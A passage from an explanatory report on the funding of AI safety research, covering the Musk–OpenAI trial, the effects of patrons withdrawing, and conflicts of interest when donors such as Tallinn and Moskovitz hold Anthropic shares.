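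"I was a fool," Musk testified, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). "I gave them free funding to create a startup." His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Molo also questioned Brockman about a journal entry from OpenAI's early days that described starting a for-profit without Musk as "morally bankrupt". Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

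OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts had come with no commitment to remain a nonprofit. They said that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself and sued only after he started a competitor. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The nonprofit owned about a quarter of a business valued at $852 billion, a stake worth more than $200 billion. That makes it hard to argue that the charity was left poor, but Musk's stronger complaint was that it had lost control of the work it exists to do.

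The jury did not decide either point. Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust from when he knew or should have known about it. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI argued that he had known the essential facts for much longer, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and its for-profit arm was created in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case on these grounds before trial, because the two sides disputed the facts.

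After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. According to Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, the jurors found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, the cut-off for the trust claim. They also rejected his other claims as late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its findings and dismissed the claims.

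Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters it was "a substantive one" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Savitt had a point, since the jurors had to reject Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing. But under the verdict form, they had to stop once they found that Musk had filed his claims too late. No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it, so other donors cannot tell from the case what such a gift obliges an AI laboratory to do.

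Musk promised to appeal, but a losing party normally has to wait until the whole case is over, and his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI. By August she had not entered that judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal review *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026).

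If Musk appeals, he will have to overcome a finding of fact, which higher courts seldom overturn. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. The jury's verdict may matter less. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though using a jury can make the outcome look more legitimate.

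A patron who wants a say in an organisation's future would do better to put the terms in writing before paying. Musk did this with his 2015 research grants by limiting how much the Future of Life Institute could spend each year, and no jury had to decide what he had meant. OpenAI defeated Musk's lawsuit, but the case threatened its restructuring for about two years while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A small nonprofit might have run out of money for lawyers long before the verdict.

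### Why some losses did more damage than others

Whether a recipient can survive losing a patron depends first on how much of its income the patron supplied and how much it has saved. Suppose a group spends $1 million a year and has $500,000 in the bank. If it loses a donor who gave 40% of its budget, it has 15 months to find another. If the donor gave 80%, it has seven and a half months. If the 40% donor goes bankrupt and the bankruptcy managers demand the return of last year's $400,000, the group has three months after repaying it.

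FTX did the most harm per dollar because its collapse ended future grants and put past ones at risk, and many of its recipients were too small to have savings. Good Ventures withdrew far less money per year and did not ask for past grants back.

Early warning helps a group only if it can use the time to find other money. OpenAI had months of argument with Musk before he left the board, and it could offer investors a share of future profits. Good Ventures' recipients also had warning, but some worked on subjects with hardly any other funders, such as shrimp welfare, and had no future profits to offer investors.

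| Patron's exit | Notice | Recipients' main protection | Other funders afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiel from MIRI | No known announcement | Several other donors | McCaleb, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave more |
| FTX Future Fund | None | Very little | Tallinn's fund more than doubled its grants in 2023 |
| Good Ventures from some subjects | Private warning before the announcement | Existing grants, savings and other donors | Tallinn's fund supported Lightcone; Good Ventures partly returned |
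| Musk from OpenAI | Months of dispute | Its ability to attract investors | Microsoft invested from 2019 |

The remaining donors did not rush to follow the first one out in any of these cases. Thiel's successors did not share his wish for faster progress, so his reasons for leaving did not apply to them. Moskovitz's doubts about Lightcone did not stop Tallinn from supporting it. Donors who disagree with each other may make fundraising harder, but they are unlikely to all lose interest for the same reason.

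Different patrons can still lose money for the same reason. Several of those best placed to help FTX's grant recipients had become much poorer when the price of ether fell in 2022. If Tallinn had needed to cut his giving the next year, two of the field's largest sources of funding would have shrunk together.

In 2021, MIRI's anonymous donor handed over all the MKR tokens at once and let MIRI spend the proceeds in stages. This protected MIRI better than a promise of yearly grants would have, because MIRI would have kept the money even if the donor had later lost interest in AI safety.

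## Whether researchers could criticise patrons who also owned AI companies

A patron who keeps funding a field can also limit it, if researchers avoid saying things that might offend the patron or cost the patron money. This is most likely when the patron owns part of a company the researchers study. Several patrons of AI safety research bought shares in companies that were trying to build AGI, and by November 2026 one of these investments was worth about a hundred times the total its owner had ever given away.

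A patron who also owns an AI company has a conflict of interest even without threatening anybody. Research might show that the company is dangerous, and the patron would lose money if investors believed it. A researcher who knows this may pick another topic.

### What the patrons owned

Thiel was still funding the Singularity Institute when he invested in DeepMind, whose founders had reached him through the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, according to millicosm's *Book Review*, a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also writes that Yudkowsky helped make the connection.

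Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to the LessWrong post *Book review*. Tallinn also invested early and joined the board. His Future of Life Institute profile lists his role as investor director. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Tallinn then led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The EA Forum lists Moskovitz among the other investors. In 2022 Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, which Tallinn also joined. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold Bankman-Fried's stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

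Tallinn's exact holding is not public. He told Äripäev (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025) that later funding rounds had diluted it considerably. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose it either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that the only large shareholders the prospectus names are Amazon and Alphabet. Holders of less than 5% who weren't selling could stay anonymous.

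The best estimate comes from Forbes, cited in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million in all and owns 1.15% of Anthropic, worth $15.6 billion at the $83 share price the company set for its stock market debut. It puts his whole fortune at a little over $20 billion, so about three-quarters of it is in Anthropic. He can't sell for several months and hasn't announced what he will do with the money.

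The size of Moskovitz's stake is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts it at between 0.8% and 2.5% of Anthropic in March 2026, without giving a source, and estimates that he invested $20 million to $50 million. He and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Sources differ on who made the first purchase. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, following CNBC, reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, whereas the EA Forum lists him as investing personally.

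In 2017 Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board without buying any shares. Good Ventures agreed to give OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky became a director as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela later co-founded Anthropic.

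| Patron or funder | Company | Money put in | Seat on the board | Holding in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiel | DeepMind | Early investment, 2010 | None of his own known | None since the sale to Google |
| Tallinn | DeepMind | Early investment | Investor director | None since the sale to Google |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million grant from 2017 | Karnofsky, 2017 to 2021 | The grant brought no shares |
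| Tallinn | Anthropic | About $60 million, 2021 and 2022 | Did not take one | About $15.6 billion at the offer price |
| Moskovitz | Anthropic | Perhaps $20–50 million, from 2021 | None of his own known | Probably billions, partly in a nonprofit vehicle |
| Bankman-Fried | Anthropic | Led the $580 million round of 2022 | None | None since the 2024 sale |

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he offered to fund OpenAI's safety research and in the end gave it nothing. Semafor's version is more likely to be right because Semafor interviewed Tallinn specifically about these investments.

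Kahn describes a smaller conflict in more detail. Tallinn's investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty, a London AI firm, when he gave the firm cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for research on making AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. Even if every dollar of the gift had raised Faculty's value by a dollar, his shares would have gained less than $70,000, so he plainly wasn't giving for profit. By contrast, a 1% fall in Anthropic's offer price would cost him $156 million, about three times what he gave away in 2024.

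### What an investor could change from inside

Tallinn argued for investing on the grounds that somebody would fund these companies anyway. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", and told Äripäev that owning shares lets him be present and talk to the people building AI. According to NDTV Profit, people familiar with the 2021 investment said he didn't expect to make money from it.

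He also said that a company concerned with safety was good to have, but that "this is proliferation", because another well-funded laboratory could make the others hurry.

The displacement argument works best for a company's first investors, who are few and whom the founders can choose. Tallinn's money displaced other investors in Anthropic for perhaps two years, but the company kept raising money after its first $124 million. Early money from people worried about AI helped it reach the point where it could raise tens of billions from investors who weren't particularly worried, and Amazon and Alphabet now own more than a quarter of the company between them.

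He declined a seat on Anthropic's board and argued that Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, should have one. Muehlhauser became a director and left in 2024. For part of that time, an employee of the field's largest funder helped govern a company whose products the funder's grantees were studying.

There is little evidence that any of these seats changed what a company did. Tallinn was a director of DeepMind before Google bought it. In a 2019 Palladium interview, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, he vouched for the safety staff at both DeepMind and OpenAI, but thought OpenAI was much better placed to use their work because DeepMind had "tacked this capability on later". Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but press reports at the time credited DeepMind's founders with that condition.

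In September 2023, while Muehlhauser was a director, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic credited some of the thinking to ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, which had no seat on its board. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally. It is not known whether Muehlhauser argued for the policy in 2023, or whether a successor with his views would have defended it in 2026.

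Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his "Plan A failed". He does credit Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns when the company could have released it much earlier. He doesn't say that he asked for this. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. That policy has since lapsed. In August 2026, Anthropic was among more than 100 technology companies that signed an open letter about superintelligence.

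The clearest use of a board seat came at OpenAI. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that September. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Shortly before, Altman had complained about a paper Toner had helped to write at Georgetown's policy centre, which Open Philanthropy had funded, because it compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Within five days Microsoft and nearly all of OpenAI's staff forced his return, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had full legal authority to remove Altman but lacked the support of the staff and of Microsoft, which supplied the computers. A patron with one seat, or 1% of the shares, would have even less power.

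### Critics and the people who paid them

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people had signed by publication, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 had signed within a week.

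The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), presented the centre as one member of a coalition, but six days later its newsletter, *AISN #86*, said the centre had led the effort.

Tallinn was very probably one of the centre's directors at the time. A conference biography from December 2023 lists him on its board, as did his Future of Life Institute profile in August 2026, and there is no sign that he left in the next three months. If he was still a director, the centre had a $15.6 billion Anthropic shareholder on its board when it told investors, just before the sale, that the company was dangerous.

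It is hard to find a stronger example of a grantee's independence in this field, and there are others.

| Public criticism | Critic's ties to patrons | Patrons' interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call for a six-month pause, March 2023, Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded it and is a director; Buterin gave by far its largest gift | Tallinn owned Anthropic shares |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence, April 2025, AI Futures Project | Tallinn's money helped to start it | Tallinn owned Anthropic shares |
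| Statement against Anthropic, November 2026, Center for AI Safety | Tallinn very probably a director; early grant from his fund in 2025 | Tallinn's stake was worth about $15.6 billion |
| Signature of Nate Soares, president of MIRI, on the same statement | $10 million from Moskovitz and up to $1.6 million from Tallinn's fund within about a year | Both own Anthropic shares |

The AI Futures Project acknowledged Tallinn's support in a comment on his overview of his 2024 giving. Its scenario is about a fictional American company, so it criticises the AI race without naming Anthropic. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was more direct in November 2026, telling The National that Anthropic's leaders warned about self-improving AI in public while boasting about it to investors in private. He urged people not to buy the company's shares.

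Tallinn has made a milder version of the criticism made by researchers he funds. He told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than the other laboratories he had seen, but that it was still "dealing with dangerous stuff" and perhaps nobody should be. His tolerance of these critics is therefore weaker evidence about patrons in general than it looks, since few people who own billions of dollars' worth of a company are willing to talk about it this way.

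The statement didn't obviously cost him anything either. Anthropic set its share price at $83 on the day the statement appeared, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading. Criticism that lowered the share price would be harder for a patron to tolerate.

Anthropic's critics can also have ties to its competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advises Musk's company xAI, which competes with Anthropic. *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference profile from SCAI, says that he receives a symbolic salary of $1 and owns no shares in xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president* reports that Kim, its new president, was an early xAI employee. One of xAI's co-founders also signed the statement. The signatories explain that they singled out Anthropic because it alone sells itself as a safety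 company. That is a fair reason, and the many signers with no connection to Musk make a plot on xAI's behalf unlikely. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signers included Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. Readers would still want to know about the signers' and the centre's connections to xAI.

### Why open criticism can't rule out silence

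If ten organisations thought Anthropic was reckless but eight kept quiet for fear of losing funding, the public would hear from two critics. It would also hear from two if only two organisations held that opinion and nobody was afraid, so the number of public critics doesn't show whether fear is keeping others quiet.

The organisations that do speak out are also not typical. The Future of Life Institute can live for years on Buterin's gift, and MIRI had savings and several patrons. Neither sells services to AI companies or needs their permission to do its work. A group of five people with one funder and eight months' money is less free to speak out, and any criticism it withholds goes unrecorded.

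The Center for AI Safety's newsletter argues that safety organisations rarely criticise Anthropic because they fear losing future funding or jobs, and it calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder. The funding claim is wrong as stated, because Moskovitz and Tuna, who don't run Anthropic, supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. But they and Tallinn, who all own part of the company, together supplied between 60% and 70%. The newsletter names nobody who kept quiet, and some people may not criticise Anthropic because they think it is the best of the laboratories, as Tallinn does.

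Most first-hand accounts come from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead research teams at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the substance of what Coxon wrote. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Both contradicted the company's more measured tone under their own names while still working there, so the pressure on them can't have been overwhelming. However, Coxon described people softening their fears for journalists and did not mention anyone protecting a donor.

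In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. Before the requirement became known, outsiders could easily have taken other former employees' silence to mean they were content with the company.

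There is less evidence about patrons. The chilling effect that Moskovitz acknowledged came from his decision to stop funding certain subjects, and Habryka criticised him openly only after Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone, which then had less to lose. No researcher is publicly known to have said that they dropped a finding because a patron owned shares in an AI company.

An anonymous survey of what researchers think of each company, and whether they have said so, could provide better evidence. It could show whether people paid by shareholders keep their views to themselves more often than people paid by others. The 2027 grants will also help. If organisations whose leaders signed the November statement keep their funding from Tallinn and Moskovitz about as often as grant recipients usually do, other recipients will have less reason to fear losing theirs.

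### The charge that donors bought influence over policy

Politicians and companies have accused the patrons of using researchers to get the laws they want, rather than of silencing researchers.

Politico published the first widely read version of this charge in October 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention away from existing harms and towards remote catastrophes. They also said that proposed licences for advanced AI would protect leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on catastrophic risk or direct their work after placing them.

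Politico was right about the money, but it is much less certain whether the money changed any law. Members of Congress have many advisers, and they would soon ignore a fellow who pushed a donor's opinions too openly. The donors' influence in the executive branch also proved fragile, since President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took up the charge, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI bills that he said were hurting start-ups, and he and other officials linked the company to effective altruism and its donors. Dario Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported could hardly have been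 designed to hurt start-ups, because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

That is a good answer about one law. The Center for AI Safety alleges nearly the opposite, that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Both charges could be true of different bills, but they suggest that Anthropic lobbies for its own interests and that its early patrons don't direct its lobbying.

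By 2026 the suspicion had spread to AI companies' warnings about danger. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported experts' view that the two companies were using these warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, at a time when they needed investors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that such talk drew attention away from harms that were already happening, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Anthropic answered that it had been asking for regulation for several years. The motives the experts described can't explain patrons' early grants, since Tallinn began giving more than a decade before Anthropic existed.

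In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents about their funders and any contact with Musk. They included the Future of Life Institute; Encode, which had campaigned for AI laws in California; and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that it was reasonable to ask whether Musk was funding groups that had joined in opposing the company's restructuring soon after he sued. Encode and The Midas Project both said he wasn't funding them.

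The question was legitimate for Encode, which had filed a brief in the case, but harder to justify for The Midas Project, which had not. Answering a subpoena takes lawyers, and a group with a handful of staff can spend more on them than on its research. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

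The patrons' opponents are also well funded. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest protection, and the field's funders already disclose some information. Open Philanthropy listed its staff's friendships, housemates and engagements when it explained its grants in 2015 and 2017. Tallinn publishes his giving each year, and MIRI names most of its large donors. None of them routinely publishes the size of a patron's holdings in AI companies alongside the grants, which is the fact a reader most needs, though Tallinn and Moskovitz could publish theirs immediately. A public list of donors would also have answered much of what OpenAI demanded in its subpoenas, but it would expose donors who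 have good reasons for wanting privacy.

Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, so some people step back from decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a conflict-of-interest rule for recommenders, but it doesn't resolve Tallinn's own conflict, because he owns AI shares and makes the final decisions. He could let someone without AI shares decide whenever an application concerns Anthropic or its competitors. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board the year his wife co-founded a competitor. METR goes further and does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models.

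Moskovitz and Tuna moved part of their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, so they can't profit personally if those shares rise. Their causes can still benefit, because a foundation that owns Anthropic stock has more to give when the company does well, and its staff and grantees know this. Selling the shares and holding something unrelated would be a better way to avoid this conflict, though Tallinn would then lose whatever access his shares give him.

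The usual advice is to have several funders, as FAR.AI does, but this helps with this conflict of interest only if the funders have different investments. The main patrons behind Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both own shares in Anthropic. A smaller grant from a patron like Buterin, whose wealth came from Ethereum, would add more independence than its size suggests.

Savings like MIRI's let an organisation keep working for a while even if it offends all its funders. A patron can provide such savings by giving several years' funding up front, as an anonymous donor did for MIRI in 2021, but few small groups have received a gift like this.

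Public funders don't own the companies, but their money brings different pressures. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of them. The Associated Press reported that Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", so researchers at an American agency might find it harder to contradict a president than a patron. Public programmes can also include private money. When the National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe AI systems in 2023, Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money.

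All these safeguards will matter more once Anthropic's founders and employees start giving. The company's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares from next spring. If the founders spent 1% of their pledge on AI safety in a year, that would be about twice the field's total philanthropic funding in 2025.

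Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that organisations hoping for some of this money remember FTX. A court is much less likely, however, to demand the return of gifts from honestly earned shares. The harder problem is that the donors would be managers and staff of a company the recipients are supposed to scrutinise. Tallinn was an outside investor who held under 2% of the shares and was openly uneasy about owning them. A donor who has spent years building Anthropic's models may find it much harder to pay somebody to argue that the company should stop.
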